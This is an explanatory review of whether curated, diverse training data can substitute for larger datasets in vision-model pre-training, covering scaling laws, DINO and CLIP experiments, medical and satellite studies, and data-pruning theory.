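# Dataset diversity versus dataset size in training vision models

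## The question and its terms

A vision model is a neural network that takes an image and produces an output such as the name of the main object, an outline of every object in view, or a list of numbers that describes the picture. These models have improved mainly because developers have given them more parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network), more images and more computation. This growth continues. For example, the models in *Xray-Visual Models* (2026) learned from billions of social media images and videos.

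Training larger models on more images takes a great deal of computation. Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *DINOv3*, put one full training run of a Meta model with 6.7 billion parameters at 61,440 hours of GPU time (a GPU is the processor that does the arithmetic) and the whole project at roughly 9 million hours. A rival argument is that much of this computation adds little accuracy, because images gathered in bulk tend to repeat one another, and that a more varied or cleaner training set would raise accuracy with less computation than extra images or a larger model. Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond neural scaling laws*, argued for discarding redundant examples, and Selva, Vittayaareekul and Miranda (2025), in *Exploring the Efficacy of Meta-Learning*, proposed "quality-aware" data selection as an answer to rising computing costs.

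The people who build very large models accept part of this. Siméoni and colleagues write that simply adding data need not produce a better model, and that successful scaling usually involves *curation*, which means deliberately choosing training data by filtering, removing duplicates, balancing, or retrieving images that resemble a chosen set. *DINOv2* (Oquab, Darcet and colleagues, 2023), which describes the predecessor of Siméoni and colleagues' model, attributes the weak results of earlier work with unfiltered images to a lack of control over quality and diversity. Hardly anyone disputes that choosing data helps, but how far it can substitute for a larger dataset remains an open question.

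### Pre-training and how it works

Nearly all the evidence concerns *pre-training*, which means training a model on a large general dataset before using it for, or adapting it to, a particular task. Someone who wants to tell 200 bird species apart may have only a few thousand labelled photographs, too few to train a good network from scratch. A pre-trained network can already detect edges, textures and shapes, and the bird classifier can build on that. Researchers call this *transfer* and the bird problem a *downstream task*. Arguments about training data are therefore usually about which pre-training dataset gives the best downstream results.

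In *supervised classification*, the oldest of the training methods that matter here, people assign each image a category from a fixed list, and training adjusts the network until its predictions match. Labels take human work and discard information. Caron, Touvron and colleagues (2021) point out in *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* that a single label often reduces a rich picture to one concept.

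*Self-supervised learning* does without labels. A program makes two altered views of one image by cropping, flipping, blurring or changing the colours, and training pushes the network to describe both views in the same way. The method of Caron and colleagues, called DINO, does this by *self-distillation*, in which one network (the student) copies another (the teacher) that is itself a slow average of the student. Each network turns its view into a probability distribution over a set of outputs with no meaning fixed in advance. Training then reduces the mismatch

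$$-\sum_i P_t^{(i)} \log P_s^{(i)},$$

where $P_t$ is the teacher's distribution and $P_s$ the student's. Only the student learns from this error. After each step the teacher's parameters $\theta_t$ move slightly towards the student's parameters $\theta_s$:

$$\theta_t \leftarrow \lambda\theta_t + (1-\lambda)\theta_s .$$

The factor $\lambda$ rises from 0.996 to 1 during training, so the teacher closes 0.4% of the gap between its weights and the student's at each step at first, and barely changes by the end. The teacher receives only large crops of each image, while the student also receives small crops and must match the teacher's output from them. Both networks could satisfy the formula by giving the same output for every image. DINO prevents this by subtracting a running average from the teacher's outputs and sharpening the result. DINOv2 and DINOv3 add a second task, in which the student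 predicts the teacher's output for image patches hidden from the student.

*Image-text matching* trains a model on images and their captions. The standard example is CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million image-caption pairs from the internet. One network processes the image and another the text, and training makes their outputs similar for true pairs and dissimilar for mismatched ones. The web pages already supply the captions, but many have little to do with the picture. Curators can therefore select data by how well the caption fits the image, which they can't do for image-only training.

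### How researchers score a pre-trained model

*Fine-tuning* continues training on the downstream task and can change every parameter. It often gives the highest accuracy, but the extra training can hide weaknesses in the pre-training data. A *linear classifier*, or linear probe, is a stricter test. Researchers freeze the network and train only one simple layer on top of its *features*, the numbers it produces for each image. *Nearest-neighbour classification* requires no further training. It stores the features of labelled images and predicts a new image's category by a vote among the closest ones. Caron and colleagues added this test because linear and fine-tuning scores vary widely with settings such as the learning rate. They found that 20 neighbours worked best in most of their runs.

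Researchers can also test CLIP models for *zero-shot accuracy*, which is accuracy on a task the model was not specifically trained for. They write each category name as a short caption, and the model assigns the image to the caption that matches it best. *LAION-5B* (Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues, 2022) reports that CLIP raised the best zero-shot score on the ImageNet benchmark from 11.5% to 76.2%.

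Which dataset appears better can depend on the test. Siméoni and colleagues trained one model on raw web images and another on a sample balanced by clustering similar images. On ImageNet, the model trained on raw images scored higher with a nearest-neighbour classifier (80.1% against 79.4%) but lower with a linear classifier (84.8% against 85.4%). These gaps are small, but many of the reported gains from better data are also small.

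ImageNet is a large database of labelled photographs. Most papers use the name for the 1,000-category subset from its annual contest, which has about 1.28 million training images. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues describe the contest in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014). The subset's variety is uneven, since more than 100 of its categories are breeds of dog (*Patterns, predictions, and actions*, 2021). YFCC100M holds 99.2 million photographs and 0.8 million videos that users of the photo site Flickr uploaded between 2004 and 2014 under Creative Commons licences (*YFCC100M*, 2015). LAION-5B holds 5.85 billion image-text pairs from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. In August 2024 its makers, LAION, released a new version without the known links to suspected child sexual abuse material (LAION, 2024).

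### Size, diversity, quality and budget

A collection of 1,000 photographs of the same street corner, shot seconds apart, is larger but less diverse than a collection of 100 photographs of 100 different places.

*Dataset size* is the number of different images, so the street-corner collection is ten times larger. *Diversity* is how much the images differ from one another in content, so the collection from 100 places is much more diverse. *Quality* is how useful a single example is for learning. For CLIP, a clear picture of a harbour is a better example with the caption "fishing harbour at dusk" than with the caption "IMG_2041". Replacing the second caption with the first improves quality without changing size or diversity.

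The *training budget* is the total number of images the model processes during training, counting repeats. Hammoud, Das and colleagues (2024), in *On Pretraining Data Diversity for Self-Supervised Learning*, write it as $C = N \times E$, where $N$ is the number of unique images and $E$ is the number of passes through them. A thousand passes through 1,000 images use the same budget as one pass through a million images. The budget and the size of the model together determine how much computation training takes.

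Researchers' measures of diversity can disagree completely. Hammoud and colleagues define it as $N/C$, the share of the budget that goes to images the model has not processed before. Barseghyan, Vanyan and colleagues, in *Beyond Data Size*, use the Vendi score, which uses the similarity between every pair of images to calculate an effective number of distinct images. The score is 1 if all the images are identical and $N$ if no two have anything in common. With a budget of 10,000, the two collections compare as follows.

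| | One street corner | 100 places |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset size | 1,000 | 100 |
| Repetition (average showings per image) | 10 | 100 |
| Diversity as $N/C$ | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Diversity as Vendi score | close to 1 | up to 100 |

Measured by $N/C$, the street corner is ten times as diverse as the 100 places. The measure makes some sense for random samples from a large mixed collection, where more images normally bring more content. But a result about "diversity" in this sense concerns the number of different images under a fixed budget, so it cannot settle whether varied images are more useful than similar ones. Barseghyan and colleagues avoid the confusion by using separate terms for unique images, repetition and diversity in one formula for downstream performance.

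Which dataset is better also depends on what the model will be used for. If it only has to monitor that street corner, the 1,000 photographs may well be the better set. Siméoni and colleagues accordingly distinguish curating data for diversity and balance from curating it for usefulness in common applications, and their training data mixes the two. Hammoud and colleagues ask whether a model that will classify pets should train repeatedly on a small set of wild animal images or make a single pass through images of a much wider range of scenes.

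### What "substitute" can mean

Anyone who says that better-chosen data can substitute for scale is making one or more of three claims, and evidence for one may have no bearing on the others.

The *fewer-images* claim is that a selected set of images gives the same accuracy as a larger but less varied set. This matters most where images are rare or need expert labels. For web images, the saving is smaller than it appears, because a good selection needs a large *pool*, the full collection of candidates. Oquab and colleagues drew on a pool of 1.2 billion images to build a training set of 142 million. Siméoni and colleagues took 1.7 billion from about 17 billion, and Schuhmann and colleagues kept just under 6 billion image-text pairs out of 50 billion. Each group kept roughly a tenth of what it had to gather.

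The *less-computation* claim is that training on a chosen set gives the same accuracy with less computation. It does not follow from the claim about fewer images. Suppose a model reaches some accuracy after one pass through a billion images, and a second model of the same size reaches it after ten passes through a chosen 100 million. The second model used a tenth of the images but the same amount of training computation. Training on more images can also take less computation. One pass through 200 million varied images might match the accuracy of ten passes through 100 million similar ones, with twice the images and a fifth of the computation.

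The total computation should also include the computation used to select the data. Oquab and colleagues ran their selection on 160 GPUs for a little under two days, or at most 7,700 GPU hours. Siméoni and colleagues report 22,016 GPU hours, on faster chips, for training the largest DINOv2 model. The selection also relied on a network already pre-trained on a large version of ImageNet, just as LAION-5B relied on CLIP to judge which captions fitted their images. This additional computation can be divided among all the models trained on the same collection, so a group that trains only once must count all of it towards a single model.

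The *higher-ceiling* claim is that a chosen set gives higher final accuracy no matter how much compute is used for training. It is the hardest claim to test, because both models have to train until neither improves. A model trained on a small, clean collection may lead early and then stall as the same images repeat, while one trained on a larger, messier collection keeps improving. Most comparisons end well before both models stop improving. Siméoni and colleagues, for instance, compared their data sources over 200,000 training steps, a fifth of the length of their main run.

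Many studies report something in between, a higher accuracy at one fixed budget. *Less is More?* examines whether a smaller dataset can improve a model for satellite images, and contrasts this aim with earlier curation work, which mostly tried to reduce computation without losing quality. A gain at a fixed budget is good evidence that the chosen data reduces the computation needed, since the model trained on it would normally have reached the other model's score sooner. But it doesn't show whether the chosen data also raises the highest accuracy the model can reach.

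A fair test of any claim about dataset size or diversity changes only the data. *20/20 Vision Language Models* (2026) studies models that answer questions about images in text, and it varies the pre-training data while holding the architecture, training recipe and amount of computation fixed. It also reports that its models needed up to about 150 times less training computation than some other models, but those models went through extensive further training after pre-training, so the difference is not due only to the choice of images.

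Comparisons between finished models can mislead about the effects of dataset diversity and size, because the models may also differ in how they were trained. In *Vision Pretraining for Dense Spatial Perception* (2026), a model trained on 161 million curated images matched or beat models trained on up to ten times as many, on tasks that need an answer for every part of the picture. The developers credited the result to a better training objective rather than to their selection of images, which used a simpler procedure than their rivals' did.

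## How vision accuracy has grown with more images

The case for larger datasets rests on experiments in which researchers train one type of model on random samples of increasing size and plot its error against the number of images. The points usually fall on a smooth curve. Researchers fit a short formula to this curve, called a *scaling law*, and use it to predict the model's error if it were trained on more images.

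### The power law

The usual formula is a power law plus a constant:

$$E(n) = a\,n^{-v} + d .$$

Here $E(n)$ is the error on test images after training on $n$ different images. The constant $d$ is the error that no amount of data removes, for instance because some test labels are wrong. The remainder, $a\,n^{-v}$, is the *reducible error*. The factor $a$ sets its size, and the exponent $v$ sets how fast it falls as $n$ grows. On a log-log plot, the reducible error is a straight line with slope $-v$.

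Halving the reducible error takes $k$ times as many images, where $k^{-v} = 1/2$, so $k = 2^{1/v}$. This is about 7 times as many when $v = 0.35$, and $2^{10}$, or about 1,000, times as many when $v = 0.1$. Suppose a model trained on a million images has 20 percentage points of reducible error. At $v = 0.35$, reducing this to 10 points takes about 7 million images, and reducing it to 5 takes about 52 million. At $v = 0.1$, the same reductions take about a billion and a trillion images.

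### Labelled photographs

Hestness, Narang and colleagues (*Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, 2017) measured the exponent of the power law relating error to dataset size for ImageNet classification and several language and speech tasks. They shuffled ImageNet, drew subsets of 1 to 800 images per category, and searched for the best network size for each subset, from 89,000 to 121 million parameters. With fewer than about 25 images per category, the networks did little better than guessing. With more, the error followed a power law.

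The exponent was 0.309 for top-1 error (how often the model's first guess is wrong) and 0.488 for top-5 error (how often the right category is missing from its first five guesses). Halving top-1 error would therefore take about nine times as much data, and halving top-5 error about four times as much. Across all their tasks, Hestness and colleagues found exponents mostly between 0.07 and 0.35, well below the 0.5 or 1 that theory had predicted. When they compared architectures on language and speech tasks, better ones lowered the error at every dataset size but did not change the exponent.

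In *Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era*, Sun, Shrivastava and colleagues (2017) tested training sets larger than ImageNet, which has about a million images. They used JFT-300M, an internal Google collection of 300 million web images that an algorithm had labelled with 18,291 categories. About a fifth of the labels were wrong. They trained a 101-layer network on random subsets of 10, 30 and 100 million images and on the full set, then fine-tuned it to detect objects. Detection scores rose logarithmically, with each tenfold increase in images adding roughly the same number of points.

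A logarithmic trend and a power law are hard to tell apart over a short range of dataset sizes. When $v \ln n$ is small, $n^{-v} \approx 1 - v\ln n$, so a shallow power law is nearly linear in $\ln n$. A logarithmic trend can't continue indefinitely, because no score can exceed 100%.

JFT-300M has about 250 times as many images as ImageNet, but pre-training on it improved results only modestly. On COCO, a standard object-detection benchmark, the score rose from 34.3 with ImageNet pre-training to 36.7 with JFT-300M. Accuracy on ImageNet itself rose from 77.5% to 79.2%.

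Some of the gain from more images may come from longer training. Sun and colleagues compared the subsets after four passes through each, so the model with 300 million images had trained 30 times longer than the one with 10 million. Training length mattered considerably on a COCO validation set, where the full-data model scored 35.0 after 1.3 passes and 36.8 after four. The ImageNet model scored 34.5.

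The same team made an early attempt to separate the effects of size and variety. They trained one model on 30 million JFT images with labels matching ImageNet's categories, and another on 30 million images from all 18,000 or so categories. The first model scored 31.2 and the second 31.9, and the team concluded that the benefit came from more images and not from more labels. That conclusion is a little hasty, because the 0.7-point gap is small but JFT-300M's entire advantage over ImageNet on the same validation set was only 2.3 points. The number of categories is also a crude measure of diversity, since photographs labeled "dog" can differ greatly in other ways.

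Earlier researchers had seen detection stop improving at 100 million Flickr photographs from YFCC100M. Sun and colleagues suggested that either the Flickr images were less varied and their labels noisier, or the networks were too small to benefit. They preferred the explanation based on network size, and their results fit it, since moving from ImageNet to JFT-300M added 1.9 points for a 50-layer network and 3.0 for a 152-layer one. They did not test whether the lower variety and noisier labels were responsible.

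### Billions of images and the limits of small models

Google Research's blog post about these results, *Revisiting the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data*, called for experiments with more than a billion images. In *Scaling Vision Transformers*, Zhai, Kolesnikov and colleagues (2021) ran such experiments on JFT-3B, a successor to JFT-300M with nearly 3 billion images. They trained vision transformers (networks that process an image as a sequence of small patches) with 5 million to 2 billion parameters.

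Their formula describes the best error reached at each level of computation $C$, whatever the mix of model size and training length. With $d$ again as the floor, it is

$$E = a\,(C + C_0)^{-b} + d .$$

The curve flattens at both ends. Even with unlimited computation, a model would keep some error, $d$. A model with almost no computation can still be right occasionally by always naming the most common category, so the constant $C_0$ keeps the error finite when $C$ is zero. Because $C$ measures computation rather than the number of images, the exponent $b$ does not show how much a larger dataset would reduce error.

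The effect of adding images has to be judged from training runs that were limited by something other than computation. One of the smallest models, with 5.5 million parameters, reached the same error with every dataset size. A model with 303 million parameters could not get below 27% error on ImageNet after pre-training on 30 million images, but reached 19% with larger datasets. Going from 1 billion to 3 billion images helped only the largest models. If accuracy stays flat as images are added, the model can therefore be too small, and the plateau is weak evidence about the data unless larger models also stop improving.

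Zhai and colleagues also report a result that dataset size alone does not easily explain. When they replaced JFT-300M with JFT-3B without increasing the model size or training length, ImageNet accuracy rose by about 1% for both small and large models. The models trained on JFT-3B were already ahead before the others had finished one pass through JFT-300M. No images had been repeated by then, so both groups had trained on the same number of different images. The difference must come from which images and labels they were trained on. JFT-3B has about 30,000 labels, for example, while JFT-300M has about 18,000. Zhai and colleagues did not isolate the cause, but they ruled out overfitting to repeated images as the whole explanation.

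### Image-text pairs: a different dataset, a different slope

Cherti, Beaumont and colleagues (2022), in *Reproducible scaling laws for contrastive language-image learning*, used public data to study how CLIP's performance scales. They trained models of several sizes on 80 million, 400 million and 2.3 billion image-text pairs from LAION, with training budgets of 3, 13 and 34 billion examples. They then fitted a power law, with no floor on the error, to the best models at each level of computation. They fitted another to three of OpenAI's original CLIP models, which were trained on a private set of 400 million pairs.

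The exponents differed between the two datasets. The right-hand columns below show how much more computation each exponent implies for halving the error, calculated as $2^{1/v}$.

| Test | Exponent, LAION | Exponent, OpenAI's data | Computation to halve error, LAION | Computation to halve error, OpenAI's data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, zero-shot | 0.11 | 0.16 | 550 times | 76 times |
| Altered or unusual ImageNet-type images | 0.13 | 0.24 | 210 times | 18 times |
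| Retrieval on COCO | 0.08 | 0.05 | 5,800 times | 1 million times |
| Retrieval on Flickr30K | 0.19 | 0.10 | 38 times | 1,000 times |

Models trained on OpenAI's data improved more steeply in classification, while those trained on LAION's improved more steeply in retrieval, which means finding the image that belongs to a caption or the reverse. The larger multiples are imprecise, because the OpenAI slopes rest on only three models and a small change in a low exponent changes the multiple greatly. The reversal between classification and retrieval is harder to dismiss, because the architectures were the same and the main known difference in training, the number of examples processed at once, changed results by only 0.2 to 0.5% in separate checks.

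Cherti and colleagues suspected that differences in the training data explained the results. OpenAI's selection procedure may have favoured images resembling ImageNet's, while LAION's CLIP-based caption filter may have produced data better suited to retrieval. They proposed testing this by varying the filter but did not do so.

A CLIP model trained on OpenAI's 400 million image-text pairs scored 75.5% on ImageNet, while one with the same architecture trained on LAION's 2.3 billion pairs scored 75.2%. On COCO image retrieval, the OpenAI model scored 61.1% and the LAION model 71.1%. This suggests that the right 400 million pairs can match a dataset nearly six times larger, but only on tasks that those pairs suit. The evidence is tentative because the models' total computation was not exactly matched.

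The study also shows that a short experiment can easily hide the value of a large dataset. For two of the smaller models, increasing the dataset from 400 million to 2.3 billion pairs brought no gain, and sometimes a loss, when training ran for 3 or 13 billion examples. At 34 billion examples, the larger dataset was clearly better. By then, training had used each pair about 85 times in the smaller dataset and about 15 times in the larger one. A larger model trained on 400 million pairs gained almost nothing in retrieval when training was extended from 13 to 34 billion examples, but improved clearly over the same range when trained on 2.3 billion pairs.

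### Satellite images

Datasets have kept growing. Siméoni and colleagues scaled both model and dataset about tenfold for DINOv3, and developers have trained image-text models on up to 100 billion pairs. Specialised fields have far fewer images, and whether collecting more is worthwhile depends on how steeply accuracy rises with the number of images.

In *Scaling Remote Sensing Foundation Models*, Wickrema, Mace and colleagues (2025) assembled more than a million full satellite scenes, each large enough to cut into thousands of training images. They trained a 1.8-billion-parameter model on each of six nested subsets, the smallest with 5,000 scenes, and fitted a power law relating loss to the number of scenes, with an exponent of 0.03. Taken at face value, this exponent means that 200 times more scenes would lower the loss by about 15%.

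The fit is weak, however. Three of the six runs got stuck early at a high loss, and the team left them out. The remaining three points lie close to a line ($R^2 = 0.94$, where 1 is a perfect fit), but almost any three steadily declining points would. With all six runs, $R^2$ is 0.18. The team also fitted the line to the total loss, so if some of that loss is irreducible, the exponent looks smaller than it is.

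Another limitation is that Wickrema and colleagues measured the loss, which reflects how well the model fills in hidden parts of an image, and left its link to downstream tasks for future work. But *Exploring the Limits of Large Scale Pre-training* describes cases where a model has to do worse on its pre-training task to do better downstream, and Zhai and colleagues saw the same when they penalised large weights in the final layer more heavily.

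Wickrema and colleagues conclude that satellite models need more diverse data, not just more data. Their experiment cannot establish this, because they balanced every subset across location, sensor, season and land cover so that larger subsets would also be more varied. To separate the effect of size from that of diversity, they would have needed a run that added many scenes of the same kinds of place.

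### Testing whether a curve predicts anything

A formula with several adjustable constants can closely fit a few data points and still predict poorly beyond them. Alabdulmohsin, Neyshabur and Zhai (2022) therefore argued in *Revisiting Neural Scaling Laws in Language and Vision* that researchers should judge a scaling law by how well it predicts the results of larger runs not used to fit it.

Some newer work follows this advice. For heart ultrasound, *Compute-Optimal Network Design for Echocardiography Myocardial Segmentation and Perfusion Quantification* (2026) fits a curve to results from 500, 1,000 and 5,000 images and uses it to predict the result at 10,000. *Data Density Scaling Laws for Image Self-Distillation* (2026) covers seven datasets, including satellite, driving and everyday photographs. It fits its laws to training runs of up to 50 million image showings and checks them on longer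 runs. It compares a law based on computation alone with others that also account for the number of unique images and how often they are repeated.

Researchers have also applied the method to tasks other than recognition. *RayDer* (2026), which describes a model that generates new views of a scene from video, fits one curve for each dataset size and then a shared formula for dataset size and computation together. Such a formula is more useful here than Zhai and colleagues' curve because researchers could in principle use it to decide whether to put further effort into images or into training.

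### Chest X-rays

In *Data Scaling Laws for Radiology Foundation Models*, Ilse, Sharma and colleagues (2025) used an unusually uniform source, about 4 million chest X-rays from the Mayo Clinic. They continued pre-training two existing medical models on nested subsets of 30,000 to 3.5 million images. The models were MedImageInsight, which learns from images and text as CLIP does, and RAD-DINO, which learns from images alone as DINOv2 does.

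They fitted a rising curve, $\alpha x^k$, to a score for detecting medical findings, where $x$ is the number of images. Given the same images, MedImageInsight had an exponent $k$ of 0.012 and RAD-DINO had one of 0.004. These can't be compared directly with the error exponents above, but they imply that the full 117-fold increase in images raised the score by about 6% for MedImageInsight and 2% for RAD-DINO. Some findings improved more than the average. For rib fractures, MedImageInsight's score rose from 45.1 before the extra training to 51.8 after training on the full set. For locating tubes and lines, RAD-DINO benefited more from additional data than MedImageInsight did.

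As in Sun and colleagues' experiment, training time grew with the dataset, from 20 minutes to nearly 41 hours, so the curves do not isolate the effect of the number of images. Only 30,000 Mayo Clinic images were enough to lift MedImageInsight above its original version on Mayo Clinic tests, although that version had already trained on about 500,000 chest X-rays and 3.3 million other medical images. RAD-DINO needed 100,000 Mayo Clinic images to surpass its original version.

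The results were different on VinDr, a public dataset from elsewhere. MedImageInsight improved with more Mayo Clinic data, but RAD-DINO got worse, falling from 60.2 for the original model to 57.7 after training on the full 3.5 million images. Ilse and colleagues suggest that RAD-DINO's original training data resembled VinDr more closely and that the model forgot some of what it had learned. VinDr has only 9,000 images, so the trend is noisy. Still, a hundredfold increase in data from one hospital did not help RAD-DINO at another.

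Results on head scans also improved unevenly. *3D Foundation Model for Generalizable Disease Detection in Head Computed Tomography* (2025) reports better downstream results as pre-training data grew from 10% to 30% to 100% of the collection, but on one small test set nearly all the improvement came between 30% and 100%.

### What the number of images leaves out

In most of these experiments, the small datasets are random samples of the large one. This is a good way to measure the effect of size because it keeps the mixture of images the same. It also means that every image counts equally toward $n$. Researchers can use the resulting curve to predict how another batch from the same source would affect accuracy under the same training recipe, but not whether a better selection of the same number of images would have helped more, because the images were sampled at random.

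Krones (2026), in *From pre-training to downstream performance*, shows how performance can vary while $n$ stays fixed. Krones continued pre-training an ImageNet-trained network on 100,000 images from one medical source, then fine-tuned it to detect 14 conditions in chest X-rays. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the network scored 0.778 without the additional pre-training. The additional pre-training raised the score to 0.804 when the images came from a separate chest X-ray collection, but lowered it to 0.773 when they were retina scans and 0.761 when they were chest CT slices. This comparison concerns relevance to the task more than diversity, but a formula containing only $n$ does not account for either.

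The power law can be used to calculate how good a selection must be to match the full dataset. Suppose a curator keeps one image in ten. If the choice were random, the reducible error would rise by a factor of $10^v$, which is 1.26 at $v = 0.1$ and 2.24 at $v = 0.35$. To offset this, the chosen images must lower $a$ by about 21% and 55% respectively, assuming that $v$ and $d$ stay the same. Selection is therefore easier to justify where the curve is shallow, which is also where adding more random images helps least.

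A selection of images that also made the curve steeper would help far more, because its advantage would grow with dataset size. Hestness and colleagues found nothing that changed the exponent. They reasoned that for a steeper curve, models would have to learn more from each additional image. They thought this might be difficult without changing the dataset, and suggested trying data filtering, among other things.

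## Theory of how selected examples can beat the power law

A simple example shows why models learn less and less from each randomly chosen image. Suppose a model has to sort photographs into day and night by brightness alone, on a scale from 0 to 1, and must learn the threshold from labelled photographs. After $n$ random photographs, the threshold could lie anywhere between the brightest night photograph and the darkest day photograph, a gap about $2/n$ wide on average. A new random photograph narrows the gap only if its brightness falls inside it, which also has a chance of about $2/n$. After 100 photographs, about one new photograph in 50 narrows the gap, and after 10,000, about one in 5,000 does. The error falls as $1/n$, a power law with an exponent of 1.

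If each new photograph came from the middle of the gap instead, the gap would halve every time. Ten photographs would shrink it about a thousandfold, and the error would fall exponentially. Selection also helps when a curator can only choose from an existing pool. In a pool of 10,000 labelled photographs, the two nearest the threshold on either side locate it as precisely as the whole pool does. But halving the error requires a pool twice as large, and the curator must already know roughly where the threshold is to find those two photographs.

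### The dimension of the data

Real images vary in many more ways than brightness, which makes the power law shallower. *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold* (Sharma and Kaplan, 2020) relates the exponent to the *intrinsic dimension* $d$ of the data, roughly the number of independent ways examples vary that matter for the task. Photographs of a cup on a turntable contain thousands of pixels, but if only the angle changes from one photograph to the next, $d$ is 1.

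Their argument starts with a smooth function on a $d$-dimensional cube. Divide the cube into small cells with sides of length $s$, which takes $N = s^{-d}$ cells, and fit a flat, sloping piece of function in each. Within a cell the fit is off by an amount proportional to $s^2$, so the squared error is proportional to $s^4$. Written in terms of the number of cells, this is

$$L \propto N^{-4/d}.$$

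Many neural networks also build their output from linear pieces, so Sharma and Kaplan conjectured that a network's loss would fall as about $N^{-4/d}$, where $N$ is now the number of parameters. Halving the width of the cells takes $2^d$ times as many parameters, or about 1,000 times as many when $d = 10$.

This theory is about model size when data is unlimited. Sharma and Kaplan suggested that dataset size should behave similarly, because a network has to interpolate between training examples, and these lie closer together when there are more of them. *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (2021) extended the theory to dataset size. If the same formula holds there, the exponent of 0.309 that Hestness and colleagues measured on ImageNet would correspond to about 13 dimensions, and an exponent of 0.1 would correspond to 40.

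The evidence is best for low dimensions. Sharma and Kaplan trained small networks to copy random networks with 2 to 19 inputs. They estimated $d$ both from the exponent and from the distances between neighbouring examples in the trained networks' final layer, and the two estimates agreed closely. The estimates also agreed for a simple image classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. For a GPT-type language model, the exponent implied 53 dimensions but the distances implied at least 90. This is consistent with the theory, because $4/d$ is strictly a lower bound on the exponent, but the gap makes the formula much less useful for prediction. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) lists this theory as one of at least three explanations of scaling laws and describes their causes as poorly understood.

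If the account is right, a collection whose images vary in more independent ways has a higher $d$, so error on test images from that collection falls more slowly as the collection grows. The account also assumes that training examples are a random sample of the data, which need not hold when a curator chooses them.

### Ranking examples with a probe

Sorscher and colleagues worked out how much choosing can help in one of the simplest learning problems. A *perceptron* multiplies each input number by a weight, adds up the results and outputs only the sign of the total. Geometrically, it divides the space of inputs with a flat boundary. The setup has four steps:

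1. A "teacher" perceptron with weights $T$ labels $P$ random inputs, each a list of $N$ numbers. The label of input $x$ is $y = \text{sign}(T \cdot x)$.
2. A "probe" perceptron trains briefly on these examples and reaches weights $J$. Each example then gets a *margin*, $m = J \cdot (yx)$. A large margin means that the example is easy for the probe, and a small one means that it is hard.
3. The curator keeps a fraction $f$ of the examples, usually those with the smallest margins.
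4. A new "student" perceptron trains to completion on the $fP$ examples that remain.

The student's test error is the angle between its weights and the teacher's, divided by 180 degrees, so an angle of 18 degrees means an error of 10%. Sorscher and colleagues calculated this error for very large $N$ and $P$ with a technique from statistical physics, treating the probe as a random set of weights at a fixed angle $\theta$ to the teacher. The results closely matched simulations with $N = 200$.

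With no selection, the error falls as one over the number of examples, as in the day-and-night problem. If the ranking is perfect ($\theta = 0$), keeping the hardest examples gives a much lower error than keeping the same number at random when the pool is large, but a higher error when it is small. Keeping the easiest examples works better for small pools, and examples of intermediate difficulty work best for medium-sized ones. An easy example lies far from the boundary, so it points roughly along the teacher's weights and helps the student find the general direction. Hard examples fix the exact position of the boundary, which is useful only once the student has found it approximately.

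Keeping a fixed fraction of the hardest examples only postpones the power law. The error falls exponentially at first as the pool grows, but then falls in proportion to one over the number of examples, whatever the value of $f$. In the day-and-night problem, if the curator always keeps the 10% of photographs nearest the threshold, those photographs are still spread at random within a band around it. Once the model has narrowed the gap to much less than the width of the band, most of the kept photographs are uninformative again.

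To avoid this, the curator has to keep a smaller fraction as the pool grows. Sorscher and colleagues found that with the best $f$ for each number of examples kept, the error falls at least exponentially with that number. They also measured the information in each additional example by how much it reduces the range of weights that still fit the data. This information approaches zero for random examples, but under the best selection it approaches 1 nat (about 1.44 bits). A yes-or-no label can carry at most one bit on average, so some of the information must come from the selection, which uses what the probe has learned about the teacher.

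The improvement is exponential only in the number of examples kept, and the pool they are selected from has to grow much faster than that number. The result is also more about informative examples than varied ones. The hardest examples all lie in a thin layer around the boundary, so in one direction they vary less than a random sample does.

### What an imperfect ranking costs

A perfect probe would already match the teacher, so a curator who had one would not need to train a student. With a realistic probe, the examples that look hardest lie close to the probe's boundary, and many of them are far from the teacher's boundary.

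Suppose the probe's weights point along the first axis and the teacher's are turned $\theta$ degrees towards the second, so that $T = (\cos\theta, \sin\theta, 0, \dots)$. The average squared distance of a kept example from the teacher's boundary is then

$$\mathbb{E}\,|T \cdot x|^2 = \mathbb{E}[x_1^2]\cos^2\theta + \mathbb{E}[x_2^2]\sin^2\theta .$$

Keeping fewer examples shrinks $x_1$, their distance from the probe's boundary, but doesn't change the distribution of $x_2$, whose average square remains 1. The examples' average squared distance from the true boundary therefore never falls below $\sin^2\theta$, and beyond some point stricter selection no longer brings them closer to that boundary.

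Sorscher and colleagues calculated that, for large pools, keeping less than 24% of the examples brings no further gain when the probe is 10 degrees off. When it is 20 degrees off, the limit is 46%. The error then returns to a power law. Both probes are fairly accurate, with test errors of only 5.6% and 11%, so exponential improvement over a long range requires a probe that is already nearly perfect.

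The same effect appeared with a real network on SVHN, a set of photographed house-number digits. The error fell below a power-law curve when the images were ranked with a probe trained for 40 passes through the data, but never when the probe was trained for only 4.

### Experiments on real images

Real networks do not have flat boundaries, so Sorscher and colleagues also trained standard image classifiers on selected subsets of SVHN, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For SVHN and CIFAR-10, they ranked images by EL2N, the average size of the error that several briefly trained networks make on each image. For ImageNet, they used a *memorization* score, which measures how much more likely a network is to predict an image's label when that image is in its training set.

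All three datasets behaved as the theory predicted. On CIFAR-10, keeping the easiest images was better when the starting set was small, and keeping the hardest was better when it was large. With larger starting sets and stricter selection, error fell faster than a power law on every dataset. For SVHN, the team trained 300 more models near the best combinations of starting set size and fraction kept, and an exponential curve fitted their errors much better than a power law. None of these starting sets is large enough to show how long the faster improvement lasts. On ImageNet, the improvement was also weaker with other scores than with memorization, which takes a prohibitive amount of computation.

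The practical saving on ImageNet was modest. Sorscher and colleagues compared ten ways of ranking its images, and the table gives top-5 accuracy, in percent, for some of them. A model trained on all the images scored 90.8.

| Ranking method | 90% kept | 80% kept | 70% kept | 60% kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 89.8 | 89.9 | 89.1 | 88.2 |
| Memorization | 90.2 | 90.7 | 89.8 | 89.0 |
| EL2N, one network | 90.5 | 90.3 | 89.8 | 88.5 |
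| Errors by ten different models | 89.4 | 89.1 | 88.7 | 88.5 |
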